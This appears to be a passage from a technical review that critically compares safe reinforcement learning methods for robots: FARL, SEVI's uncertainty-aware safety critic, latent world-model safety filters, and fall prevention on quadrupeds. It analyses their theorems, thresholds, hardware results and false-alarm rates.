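The study includes a theorem meant to explain how FARL can improve safety and performance together. It is stated in terms of advantage, which is how much more reward an action leads to than the policy's average action in the same state. Let p_risk be the probability that the task policy proposes a risky action, δ the gap in advantage between safe and risky actions, and ε_rec the rate at which the recovery policy proposes an unsafe one. The theorem reads

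gain with FARL ≥ gain without FARL + E[p_risk] · δ · (1 − ε_rec) − O(ε_rec)

where the last term is a loss that shrinks along with ε_rec.

Most of this conclusion is already in the assumptions. One is that the recovery policy proposes a safe action in any state with probability at least 1 − ε_rec, so recovery rarely fails. Another is that the advantage of safe actions exceeds that of risky ones by at least δ. If both hold, replacing a risky action with a recovery action gains about δ each time, and the theorem adds up those gains.

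In the January version, the second assumption concerned safe actions in general. The proof needs it to hold for the recovery policy's own actions, which could be safe but useless, like backing away from the vase and stopping. In a later workshop version, Li and colleagues close this gap by assuming, rather than proving, that the recovery policy's safe actions are better than the task policy's risky ones.

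The assumption is reasonable when a failure eliminates the reward for the episode, but doubtful when the risky action is also the fast one, such as pushing an object close past the vase with a small chance of touching it. The theorem also doesn't account for missed or false alarms. It classifies actions as safe or risky using C_H, which is only an estimate on the robot.

The average advantage of a policy's own actions is zero by definition, so the "gain without FARL" in the proof is zero too. The theorem therefore compares the actions executed while collecting data, before PPO has learned anything from them, and doesn't describe the trained policy either. On hardware, the robot without FARL gained more reward in two of the three tasks, although differences of that size could be noise.

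### An alarm for unfamiliar situations

FARL's predictor may give a confident low score in a situation it has never seen. Shithil and Liu's SEVI addresses this problem with a safety critic that outputs both the risk of a violation and the uncertainty of that risk estimate. Either one can trigger the recovery policy.

The uncertainty comes from a technique that Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, introduced. An ordinary network outputs a single prediction. An evidential network outputs four numbers, which describe the prediction as if it were an average of earlier measurements. The first, m, is the prediction. The second, ν, is the number of imaginary measurements behind it. The other two, α and β, describe how widely the measurements scatter, with an estimated variance of β / (α − 1). The uncertainty is that variance divided by the number of measurements:

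uncertainty = β / (ν · (α − 1))

This is the usual rule for the variance of an average. If the scatter is 1, a prediction based on one imaginary measurement has an uncertainty of 1, and a prediction based on ten has an uncertainty of 0.1.

The network learns ν during training without being given target values for it. One part of the training loss rewards a good fit to the data. The other is a penalty equal to the size of the error times (2ν + α), so strong evidence adds more to the loss the further off the prediction is.

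Shithil and Liu use this method to train a safety critic on the recursive risk equation. They convert the target risk from a probability to log-odds, because the method is designed for numbers without an upper or lower limit, then convert the prediction back to a probability. They train two such critics and use the higher of the two risks and the higher of the two uncertainties. In the physical USB task, the recovery policy takes over if the risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45. Shithil and Liu chose both thresholds before online learning, using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts.

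The risk threshold is very permissive. An action with an even chance of causing a violation scores at most 0.5, so it is allowed. (The da Vinci experiments used a threshold of 0.05.) If a violation is certain to happen, though, a perfect critic with SEVI's discount factor of 0.99 would raise the alarm 42 steps, or 4.2 seconds, ahead. The risk threshold thus catches failures that are nearly inevitable, and the uncertainty threshold has to catch much of the rest.

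It is doubtful whether a fixed uncertainty threshold can do that job. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, showed that the data do not determine ν, because the network can lower ν, adjust β to compensate, and fit the data equally well. In their experiments, ν mostly reflected how quickly the network had learned to fit each region. They concluded that only relative differences in the uncertainty are informative. A value of 0.45 then has no fixed meaning, and engineers would have to choose a new threshold for each newly trained critic.

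Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, mainly for networks that classify inputs. They found that evidential methods measure uncertainty poorly and work more like detectors of unfamiliar inputs. This is less of a problem for SEVI, because the switch needs roughly that kind of detector.

Shithil and Liu's own test supports that reading. They recorded the arm getting stuck between two video ports and trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 of these failures. On 50 further recordings from the same spot, the uncertainty fell as the training data grew.

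The recovery policy learned from 200 trajectories in which an operator steered the arm away when it was close to failing. Training favored actions that had a low risk score and stayed close to the operator's. As in Recovery RL, the score comes from the same critic that raises the alarm, so the critic's errors can affect both the alarm and the recovery, though staying close to the demonstrations limits the damage. When high uncertainty triggers the alarm, the recovery policy may also be in a situation that its demonstrations don't cover.

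The critic almost certainly stayed fixed during the runs. Shithil and Liu describe training it offline and updating only the task policy online, and they kept the thresholds fixed. Updating the critic would also have been awkward, because a person labelled its hardware data by marking the first moment of failure in each recording.

### Three-hour sessions with a USB connector

In the hardware test, the arm had to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot. Entering a keep-out region on the motherboard or pressing too hard counted as unsafe. Each attempt lasted up to 12 seconds. The team trained each method in three separate three-hour sessions and tested each final policy on 50 attempts. The failure count includes each continuous failure once, however long it lasts, unlike FARL's hardware figure.

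| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training with demonstrations (SERL) | 56 ± 7 | 71% |
| Standard training (SAC) | 49 ± 4 | 61% |
| SAC with a safety penalty | 37 ± 6 | 70% |
| Switch with an ordinary safety critic | 35 ± 3 | 68% |
| Switch with SEVI's critic, risk only | 32 ± 5 | 66% |
| Full SEVI, risk and uncertainty | 15 ± 4 | 83% |

Full SEVI had the highest success rate and 57 per cent fewer unsafe events than the switch with an ordinary critic. It still had 15 unsafe events in three hours, or one every 12 minutes. Its thresholds were set using 50 failed attempts, which is more than the 41 events it avoided per session compared with SERL, although all three sessions used the same thresholds.

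Without the uncertainty threshold, SEVI's critic did about as well as the ordinary one. Switching with the ordinary critic did no better than a simple penalty. Switching did better on the da Vinci, where Recovery RL clearly beat a penalized policy.

The improvement from 32 events to 15 therefore seems to come from the second threshold. Part of it may come from intervening more often, since a second threshold can only add interventions. Lowering the risk threshold would also add them, and Shithil and Liu did not compare the full system with a risk-only switch that intervened equally often.

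The intervention share is reported only as a curve from one hardware session, with no overall figure. In that session it declined as training went on. The decline could mean that the task policy was proposing fewer dangerous actions, or that it had drifted towards dangerous actions that the frozen critic misses. Session totals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### How often SEVI's critic was wrong

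Shithil and Liu also scored the critics on recorded attempts, some in the normal setting and some with new objects on the table and rearranged cables.

| Critic | Unsafe attempts caught, normal | Safe attempts passed, normal | Unsafe attempts caught, changed scene | Safe attempts passed, changed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety critic | 58% | 81% | 51% | 65% |
| SEVI, risk only | 52% | 80% | 54% | 64% |
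| Full SEVI | 82% | 86% | 57% | 91% |

In the normal setting, full SEVI missed 18 per cent of the unsafe attempts and raised a false alarm on 14 per cent of the safe ones. The share of alarms that are false depends on how common unsafe attempts are. If 50 of 1,000 attempts were heading for a violation, the critic would catch 41 of them and also flag 133 safe attempts, so about three in four alarms would be false.

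In the changed scene, full SEVI missed 43 per cent of the unsafe attempts. It flagged a smaller share of both unsafe and safe attempts than in the normal scene, although an uncertainty alarm should go off more often in unfamiliar surroundings. Its uncertainty estimates still ranked cases well, scoring 0.94 out of 1 in the changed scene and 0.92 in the normal one on a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. This pattern is expected if Meinert and colleagues are right that the order of the values holds up but a threshold chosen in one setting may be wrong in another. None of the online training took place in the changed scene, so nobody knows how many unsafe events the weaker detection would have caused.

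When a second trigger was added to the same critic, the share of safe attempts that passed rose from 80 to 86 per cent in the normal setting and from 64 to 91 per cent in the changed one. A second trigger can only flag more attempts, so this share should have fallen or stayed the same. The two versions must have differed in some other way, perhaps in their risk thresholds or trained networks, so the table does not isolate the effect of the uncertainty estimate.

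SEVI's speed advantage matters little on this robot because the arm acts only every 100 milliseconds. SEVI's critic takes 2.6 milliseconds per decision, and an ensemble of five critics, a common way to estimate uncertainty, takes 8.2. In the normal setting, the ensemble caught as many unsafe attempts as SEVI (82 per cent) but raised more false alarms. In the changed scene, the ensemble caught only 43 per cent.

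The study also reports how long after the start of an attempt each critic first detects danger. SEVI's first alarm came after about three seconds on average. Without the time of the failure, that figure doesn't show how much warning the robot had.

### Labels, resets and the cause of each failure

People supplied the safety labels in both studies. For FARL, an operator steered the arm into failures and judged when it was close enough to failure to demonstrate a recovery. Li and colleagues tracked objects with a camera, but they do not explain how they detected failures during the 50 training episodes. For SEVI, a person marked the first moment of failure, and the software labelled every later step of that recording as unsafe.

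Neither study reports who reset the scene between attempts. FARL defines failures as those that need a person to intervene, and in Disturbed Push someone also had to move the flower throughout training. The comparison in that task is fair only if the person moved it in much the same way for both methods.

Neither study separates missed alarms from failed rescues in its hardware runs. SEVI's results allow a rough inference, because all three switching systems used the same recovery policy and differed only in what triggered it. The system that missed 42 per cent of unsafe attempts had 35 unsafe events per session, the one that missed 48 per cent had 32, and the one that missed 18 per cent had 15. This suggests that missed alarms caused many of the remaining events, as they did on the da Vinci. FARL's hardware results don't allow a similar inference, because Li and colleagues report neither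 the predictor's accuracy nor how often the recovery policy took over.

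## Safety filters that imagine the outcome of an action

FARL's world model simulates the current task policy for a few steps and adds up the failures it predicts. A latent safety filter also uses a world model, but it estimates whether the robot could still avoid failure after the proposed action by taking the best available actions from then on. "Latent" refers to the world model's internal state z. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) designed the method in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* for failures that are easy to see but hard to write as a formula, such as sweets spilling from a soft bag.

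### Building the filter

The team first trained the world model on recorded robot data. For the bag task, they recorded 1,300 trajectories on a Franka arm. In 1,000, the arm moved randomly, in 150 it picked up the bag without a spill, and in the other 150, which were staged failures, sweets fell on the table. For the encoder, they used DINOv2, an existing image network, and left it unchanged.

They then train a failure classifier ℓ(z), which should give a positive score to safe states and a negative one to failures. One of the researchers went through the recordings and marked the frame from which spilled sweets were visible, and every later frame counted as a failure. This took about 2.5 hours, or seven seconds per recording. The classifier is a small two-layer network, trained to minimise

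average over safe frames of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over failure frames of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

A safe frame adds to this loss if its score is below δ, and a failure frame adds to it if its score is above −δ. Without the margin δ, the network could reach zero loss by scoring every frame zero.

The classifier recognises a spill only once it has happened, so the team uses reinforcement learning inside the world model to learn a safety value V:

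V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the predicted state after action a. The value of a state is the lower of its own classifier score and the best value that any action can reach next. Suppose the sweets are still in the bag and the classifier scores this state 0.8, but the arm has pulled so hard that every action leads to a spill scored −0.5. The value is then already −0.5. A negative value means the robot can no longer avoid the failure.

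For training, the researchers use a discounted version of the equation:

V(z) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(z) + γ · min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

They set γ to 0.9999. If safe states score 1 and failures −1, a state that is certain to lead to failure in 100 steps still has a value of −0.98. The discount therefore hardly limits how early the alarm can come. On the da Vinci, the discount kept even a perfect critic from warning more than five steps ahead.

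Checking every possible arm movement to find the maximum in the equation is impossible, so a second network, the recovery policy, learns to propose the action with the highest predicted value. It trains entirely on runs that the world model predicts, starting from recorded observations. Unlike FARL and SEVI, it therefore needs no demonstrations of recoveries.

On the robot, 15 times a second, the filter predicts the result of the proposed action. If the value of the predicted state is 0.3 or lower, the recovery policy takes over. The value calculation doesn't use the task policy, so the same filter can in principle check actions from any policy or from a human operator.

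### Escapes that exist only in the model

Reinforcement learning searches for actions with a high predicted value. An action may score well because it is safe, or because the world model wrongly predicts that the danger will disappear. Training the recovery policy does not reveal which is true, since the robot never tries the action.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a world model wrongly predicting a safe outcome for a simulated car. The model's training data had no recordings of the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place.

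An imagined escape of this kind can lead the filter to overvalue states that lead into danger, which causes missed alarms. If the alarm does go off, the recovery policy may attempt an escape that works only in the model, and fail. Longer training can make both problems worse because it gives the search more time to find errors in the world model, which remain because the model is frozen.

Nakamura and colleagues stopped the predicted runs in their car simulation after 25 steps, before the predictions could drift far from the recorded data. Gaps in the training data can also cause false alarms. When they trained a world model on data without right turns, the filter rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

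### The bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues tested one filter on the Franka arm with a teleoperator and with two policies trained to imitate human demonstrations. The filter stopped the teleoperator from pulling the open bag up sharply by its closed end and slowed sideways movements. It did not intervene when the teleoperator lifted the bag by its open end. The team gives no counts for these tests.

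The strong policy had learned from 100 careful demonstrations. It spilled one sweet in 15 runs without the filter and one in 15 runs with it, so the filter had no visible downside. The weak policy had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which the opening was sealed so nothing could fall out. Without the filter, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in four of 15, losing a single sweet in three of them and about a quarter of the contents in the other. These figures exclude runs in which the policy failed to grasp the bag.

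To test unfamiliar conditions, Nakamura and colleagues replayed a recorded unsafe lift. The filter prevented spills from Skittles bags in two new colours and on a table covered with a black cloth. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. In the Classic test, the recovery policy took over before the sweets fell but did not prevent the spill. They suggest that the encoder represented the bags as similar, but the world model had learned how only one kind of bag moves.

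The study doesn't report how often the weak policy still completed the lift under the filter. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a later version of the task, with 60 trials per method from three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the recovery policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
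| Smallest safe correction | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switch prevented every spill, but the robot lifted the bag no more often than before. The switch did not reduce safe lifts from the starting position where the policy always behaved safely, but it cut them from 15 to 5 per cent from the position where the policy's behaviour varied.

The filter in the last row samples up to 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds. It executes the one closest to the task policy's proposal that does not let the safety value fall too fast. This only works if the value can rank similar actions. An ordinary classifier's score jumps at the edge of failure, so most actions look equally safe until the last moment. The researchers smoothed the score with a penalty on steep changes. Ranking also failed because the value had been trained on the recovery policy's behaviour, which rarely includes what a task policy does,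 such as dragging the bag along the table, so they took half of the training runs from a task-oriented policy. Without that change, the corrected actions became erratic and the robot spilled in 20 per cent of trials in a separate lifting test.

This second improvement weakens the claim that one filter can guard any policy, because the method assumes that the task-oriented policy is available before the filter trains and does not change during training. If the policy were still learning, those training runs would become out of date.

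### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues' remedy for imagined escapes, called UNISafe, counts an unfamiliar prediction as a failure. For the hardware task they trained an ensemble of five small networks to predict the world model's next internal state. Each network outputs a range of likely states, and the filter calculates

u = H(average of the five predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

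where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If all five networks predict the same wide range, the two terms are equal and u is zero, because the outcome is random but familiar. If each network confidently predicts something different, u is large.

The filter then replaces the classifier score with

min{ ℓ(z), κ · (ε_u − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. The score becomes negative whenever u exceeds the limit ε_u, so the recovery policy gains nothing from a jump to safety that the ensemble disagrees about. In a simulation with few recordings near the obstacle, the share of unsafe states that the filter rated safe fell from 30 to 5 per cent. The advantage disappeared once the data included 500 random drives, when both filters reached the same accuracy.

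The team set ε_u by conformal calibration, a statistical method that picks a limit from held-out recordings. They used 30 recordings for the hardware task. For a new recording of the same kind, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that no more than a tenth of the steps exceed the limit. This controls false alarms in familiar situations but not missed alarms, because the calibration uses no examples of unfamiliar situations.

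In the hardware test, the Franka arm pulled blocks from a Jenga tower. The training data contained 720 recordings, 90 of them failures. The researchers then replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower fell in 82 per cent of the replays with the original filter and in 8 per cent with UNISafe. The original filter intervened in 8 per cent of time steps and UNISafe in 19 per cent, even though the researchers had given the original filter a more cautious value threshold.

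A filter that froze the arm at the first step would have had no failures in this test, so the result does not measure needless interventions. Seo and colleagues' simulated block-pulling task gives some idea of their effect.

| Task policy (simulation) | Filter | Failed | Ran out of time | Succeeded | Intervention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
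| Reinforcement learning | Original | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7% |
| Reinforcement learning | UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% | 38% |
| Imitation | None | 44% | 4% | 52% | 0% |
| Imitation | Original | 51% | 7% | 42% | 9% |
| Imitation | UNISafe | 15% | 28% | 57% | 38% |

The imitation policy failed more often with the original filter than with no filter. The world model's training data came from the other policy, which may explain the difference. UNISafe prevented most of the failures, but more than a quarter of the runs ended without a result.

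Seo and colleagues add a hand-coded fallback for when even the recovery policy's action leads to an unfamiliar situation: the robot halts so that a person can step in. In Jenga demonstrations, the arm kept working when only the target block had a new colour and halted when the whole scene looked very different.

### Measuring the model's error as it happens

The networks in an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that entered a slippery zone and moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below its limit until the car crashed.

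Their own filter compares each prediction ẑ with the internal state z that the encoder computes from the next camera image:

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

The filter uses recent prediction errors to set a radius q around the next predicted state, then decides whether to intervene based on the lowest safety value it finds within that radius. When the predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter behaves much like the original. Larger errors widen the radius, so the filter intervenes earlier. A cap on the radius keeps the search away from internal states that do not correspond to any physical state.

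Only the trigger adapts. The world model, the safety value and the recovery policy stay the same, so the robot gets an earlier warning but responds to it in the same way.

On hardware, a Franka arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and any tomato that landed outside counted as a failure. The world model learned from 350 successful and 150 failed recordings. Cao and Bansal tested three conditions:

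- ordinary throws like those in the training data
- forceful throws, in which the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan
- stale observations, in which the world model received its input ten steps late, a delay of two thirds of a second

The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws with each of four filters under three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. In ordinary throws, all four filters prevented many failures. In forceful throws, the new filter and UNISafe still prevented many, but the original filter and ACoFi, which adjusts its threshold according to inconsistencies in the safety value, prevented few. With stale observations, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best filter.

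The successful throws tested whether a filter would spoil a throw that would otherwise have succeeded. Cao and Bansal chart how many still succeeded, but they discuss only the failures prevented. In a simulated task where an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, more runs stayed unfinished under their filter when they made the world model less accurate. They say this happened because the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention. With the less accurate model, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled.

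Cao and Bansal also prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With their hardware settings, the limit is a fraction 0.2 + 0.25 + 17/T of the time steps, where T is the number of steps in the run, and it holds with at least 75 per cent probability. In a ten-second run of 150 steps, the error could exceed the radius in 56 per cent of steps without violating the guarantee. The proof also assumes that the robot's runs resemble the calibration recordings, which may not be true once the recovery policy intervenes.

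### Specifying the failure with a picture

These filters all guard against a failure that someone defined before training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user supply an image of an unwanted outcome while the robot is in use. It replaces the classifier with a similarity score between the current state and that image. During training, random images from the recordings serve as the failure to avoid, so the safety value and the recovery policy learn to take any such image as input.

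In the hardware test, a Franka arm swept chocolates across a table with a brush. The team replayed 30 recorded sweeps that headed towards a forbidden region. With AnySafe, the chocolates were too close to the region in fewer than 2 per cent of states, and the success rate was higher than with a set of three filters trained for fixed regions. The user can make the robot keep a greater distance by changing one calibration setting.

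AnySafe still needs labels, because the raw image features did not match people's judgment of which failures are similar. The team trained the similarity score on 300 recordings labelled with the positions of the objects. They assume that the user's image resembles something in the world model's training data, so the filter cannot guard against a kind of accident that is absent from that data.

### How many safe actions a filter blocks

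None of these hardware studies reports a false-alarm rate. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) reports false-alarm rates for three filters in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball past a block. The researchers calibrated each filter to let through about 2 per cent of dangerous actions and counted how many safe actions it refused.

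| What the filter reads (simulation) | Safe actions refused | Block hazards missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's internal state | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The same, with safety labels added to the world model's training | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 per cent of its goals, but 48 per cent of episodes ended in a collision. All three filters cut collisions to 7 per cent or less, though the first two did so partly by stopping the ball before it reached its goal.

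The encoder caused this problem because it gave the world model almost the same internal state wherever the block stood, even though the camera images showed the block. A filter that reads only this state cannot distinguish a blocked path from a clear one, however good its classifier is. The problem was hard to see in the overall miss rate because most hazards came from the walls. It is unknown whether the encoders in the Franka experiments lose details in the same way.

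### The guarded policies did not learn

In the Franka experiments, the actions came from a teleoperator, a recording or a policy that had finished training. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) also filters actions from a source that is not learning, a waypoint controller on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. None of these experiments shows whether missed alarms become more common when a task policy trains with the filter running.

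A policy trained with such a filter may learn to exploit its errors, because training would reward actions whose safety the filter overestimates when it predicts an escape that would not happen. Calibration offers little protection, because its guarantees apply to actions like those in the calibration data, and a policy's actions change as it learns. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their filters on random actions and left extending this to actions chosen by a planner for future work.

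Learning could also help the policy work with the filter so that it disrupts the task less. The imitation policies stalled partly because they had no experience of continuing after an intervention, which a policy could gain by training with the filter on. Replaying recordings cannot test this effect either, because the commands stay the same whatever the filter does. Nakamura and colleagues suggested in their first study that a fixed filter could let engineers improve a task policy safely, but they did not train a policy with the filter on.

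## Preventing falls while a quadruped learns on hardware

An arm can usually stop when its filter finds no good action, as Seo and colleagues' arm did in the Jenga demonstrations, but a walking robot often can't, because stopping in mid-stride may cause a fall. Unlike in the filter experiments, the task policy in the quadruped studies keeps learning on the robot while the protection is active.

In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), Ha, Xu and colleagues trained a Minitaur, a 7 kg quadruped with eight motors, to walk from scratch without simulated data. They wanted the robot to learn without needing a person to pick it up after each fall and carry it back to the start.

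### A tilt limit and a stand-up routine

Their safety constraint limits how far the torso may tilt:

f_s = min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|)

An inertial sensor on the robot measures both angles. The margin f_s is positive while the torso is within both limits and negative once it exceeds either. Ha and colleagues chose this constraint to prevent forward and backward falls, which easily damage the motors. They do not give a separate angle at which a tilt counts as a fall.

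A neural network learned to predict the future margin, or how far the robot will be from the tilt limit, for each state and action. It is similar to a safety critic, except that a safety critic predicts the probability of a fall. The system used the predicted margin only as a penalty, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, and never to block an action.

The constraint applies to the average margin across episodes at each time step, so it can hold even if the robot sometimes falls. The margin is 15° when the torso is level and −60° when it is on its side. If the robot lay on its side in one episode out of five and stood level in the other four, the average would be zero and the constraint would hold.

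When the robot still fell, a scripted stand-up routine pushed the leg on the fallen side or changed the leg angles until the robot rolled back upright. A cardboard box under the body gave the legs room to move. Because floor space was limited, a scripted scheduler chose the walking direction before each episode so that the robot headed for the centre of its area. The robot learned a separate policy for each direction, so it continued training as it walked back.

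On flat ground, the robot learned to walk forward and backward in about an hour and a half, over 135 episodes, without a human reset. It fell 16 times and flipped over 33 times, and the stand-up routine restored it all 49 times. Without the scheduler it would have left its area 40 times, so the two scripts together replaced about 89 human resets. For comparison, Ha and colleagues say in one passage that an earlier system by Tuomas Haarnoja and others needed about a hundred manual resets, and in another that it needed hundreds. Most of their own flat-ground runs needed none, but a few needed some because the robot got stuck in a corner.

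On average, the robot went down more than once every three episodes. The session's 60,000 steps, at about 50 steps a second, amount to only 20 minutes of walking, so it fell or flipped roughly every 24 seconds. Falls cause little damage or delay for a light robot that can get up by itself, and that explains more of the result than the learned constraint does.

A person had to reset the robot 20 to 30 times on a soft mattress and on a doormat with crevices, mainly because the training area was smaller, but also because the stand-up routine failed when a foot was stuck firmly in a crevice. Ha and colleagues do not report how many times the robot fell on these surfaces.

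No hardware run was done without the constraint, so its effect on the real robot is unknown. In simulation, the robot fell about 40 times in 150,000 steps with the constraint, far fewer than without any safety term, but a fixed penalty with a well-chosen weight reduced this to 10. The constraint's adjustable multiplier is still useful because finding the right fixed weight on a real robot would take many falls.

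### A trigger made of thresholds

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, used a switch instead of a penalty, and they deliberately avoided a learned predictor. Their trigger is a region of states that engineers wrote down. On the Unitree A1, a 12.7 kg quadruped, the recovery behaviour takes over if any of these conditions holds:

- the body is lower than 0.2 m or higher than 0.3 m
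- roll or pitch exceeds 0.26 radians, about 15°
- the sideways speed exceeds 0.5 m/s
- the roll rate exceeds 0.5 radians per second

Yang and colleagues started from capturability theory, which concerns where a robot would have to step to come to rest. They first set limits that kept this point within 0.1 m, then adjusted them on the real A1 while a random policy drove it, until the recovery behaviour could prevent falls. They don't say how often the robot fell during this tuning. Any such falls serve the same purpose as staged failures, and the training totals don't include them.

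The task policy chooses gait parameters, such as the stepping frequency and how long each foot stays in the air, and a model-predictive controller turns them into motor torques 250 times a second. The controller uses a simplified physical model of the body to plan the forces at the feet, so even an untrained policy produces something like a gait.

When the recovery behaviour acts, the algorithm stores the action the task policy proposed, as Recovery RL does, and also subtracts 1 from the reward. This trains the policy directly to stay out of the trigger region.

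| Task on the real A1 | Training time | Falls | Intervention share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 45 min | 0 | 20% at first, near 0% at the end | 34% less energy |
| Catwalk (narrow gait) | 29 min | 0 | 6.8% in the first update | Feet 40.9% closer together |
| Two-leg balance | 28 min | 4 | 82.5% at first, 67.5% at the end | Up to four jumps on two legs |

The article reports only that the robot fell fewer than five times in the third task. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) reports four falls and says that the robot walked back to its starting position by itself after each episode.

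The three training times add up to 102 minutes, but the article's abstract gives 115. The article doesn't explain the difference, though the 45-minute figure leaves out automatic position resets and battery changes, which might account for it.

The robot did not fall during the 74 minutes spent on the first two tasks. If falls occur randomly at a constant rate, this result is compatible with one fall every 25 minutes. Even that rate would be a large improvement on the Minitaur's record, though the robots, controllers and gaits are too different for a direct comparison. Yang and colleagues say that their baselines without this switch could not collect the ten trajectories needed for one policy update on the robot without falling.

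In the two-leg task, the A1 balances on one front foot and the opposite hind foot. The recovery controller ran for most of the 28 minutes of training, so the task policy controlled the robot for only 5 to 9 minutes. Four falls in that time is a much worse record than four falls in 28 minutes. The policy for this task was first trained in simulation, while the policies for the other two tasks started from scratch.

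All four of those falls would count as failed rescues, because the trigger always fires before a fall. The study defines a fall as the body dropping below 0.1 m, and the trigger fires as soon as the body is below 0.2 m. It can still fire too late, since a body in free fall covers the 0.1 m between the two thresholds in 0.14 seconds. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to imperfections in both the recovery policy and the trigger region.

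### Two parts that changed on the real robot

Yang and colleagues describe two further components that they did not use in their hardware experiments. The first is a learned recovery policy, which they trained in simulation by pushing the robot at random and rewarding it for returning to a steady stance. A model-predictive controller tuned in simulation worked better on the real A1, possibly because it has fewer parameters that can be wrong for the real robot, so they used that instead. The hardware experiments therefore relied on a hand-set trigger and a hand-coded fallback.

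The second is the look-ahead check. In the full method, a simplified physical model predicts the next w steps under the task policy, and control returns to the task policy only if none of the predicted states is in the trigger region. This prevents rapid switching between the two policies at the edge of the region. On the A1, the team set w to zero because the computation took too long, and made each recovery last one second.

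The article's theorem assumes linear dynamics and bounds how much task performance the planner loses when the physical model is inaccurate. The hardware trigger made no predictions with that model, so the theorem explains little about the falls on the A1.

### A learned critic that intervened in three steps out of four

Yang and colleagues made a rare direct comparison between a hand-set trigger and a learned one on a real legged robot. For the learned trigger, they ran Recovery RL on the catwalk task with a safety critic they had pre-trained in simulation. Neither method had a fall during the first policy update, but the hand-set trigger gave control to the recovery behaviour in 6.8 per cent of steps and the critic in 75.6 per cent.

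Most of the critic's interventions were probably false alarms. With the hand-set trigger, an equally untrained policy controlled the robot for 93.2 per cent of the steps without falling, so the critic can't have needed to take over three quarters of the time. These interventions reduce the task policy's experience. Of the 4,000 steps used for one update, the task policy controlled about 3,730 under the hand-set trigger and 980 under the critic.

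However, the comparison is very short, with only 4,000 steps from ten trajectories. That is 32 seconds at the article's policy rate of 125 steps a second, or about a minute at the 0.016 seconds per step it gives for the look-ahead. Zero falls in ten trajectories would not be surprising even for a method that falls in one out of ten on average, so the test provides almost no evidence about which trigger is safer. The difference of 69 percentage points in the intervention share is harder to attribute to chance.

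Yang and colleagues blame the critic's simulated training experience, which came from a policy trained to cause as many violations as possible. A safety critic's score depends on the actions that follow, so this critic learned how dangerous each state would be if the robot then tried to fall over. If such a policy could topple a standing robot in ten steps, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the critic would score standing still at 0.35, even though a sensible policy could keep the robot standing indefinitely.

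### Whether the critic got a fair test

The diagnosis is plausible, but it applies to only one way of training a critic. On the da Vinci, Recovery RL kept updating its critic during exploration, which lets the critic learn that ordinary behaviour is mostly harmless. A result from the first policy update gives the critic little time to learn this. Yang and colleagues say Recovery RL needed many more steps to learn on the quadruped, but they don't report its intervention share later in training.

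The tuning was also unequal. The team adjusted the hand-set region on the real A1, whereas the critic was trained in simulation, and the article describes no hardware tuning of the critic's threshold. Raising that threshold would have reduced the interventions, perhaps to a similar level, but nobody measured how many more falls it would have caused.

The simulated version of the catwalk task used a different quadruped, the 24 kg Laikago, and its figures are averages over five training runs.

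| Trigger (simulation) | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL's critic | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |
| Hand-set region, no look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| Hand-set region, 10 steps of look-ahead | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| Hand-set region, 20 steps of look-ahead | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Strictest region, 10 steps of look-ahead | 275 | 246,651 | 677 |

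Here the simulated critic intervened about four times as often as the standard version of the hand-set trigger and still allowed 603 falls, compared with 335 for the trigger. A different threshold could have reduced either the interventions or the falls, but would probably have increased the other. The critic was poor at telling dangerous states from safe ones, not just too cautious, which supports Yang and colleagues' view that its training was at fault.

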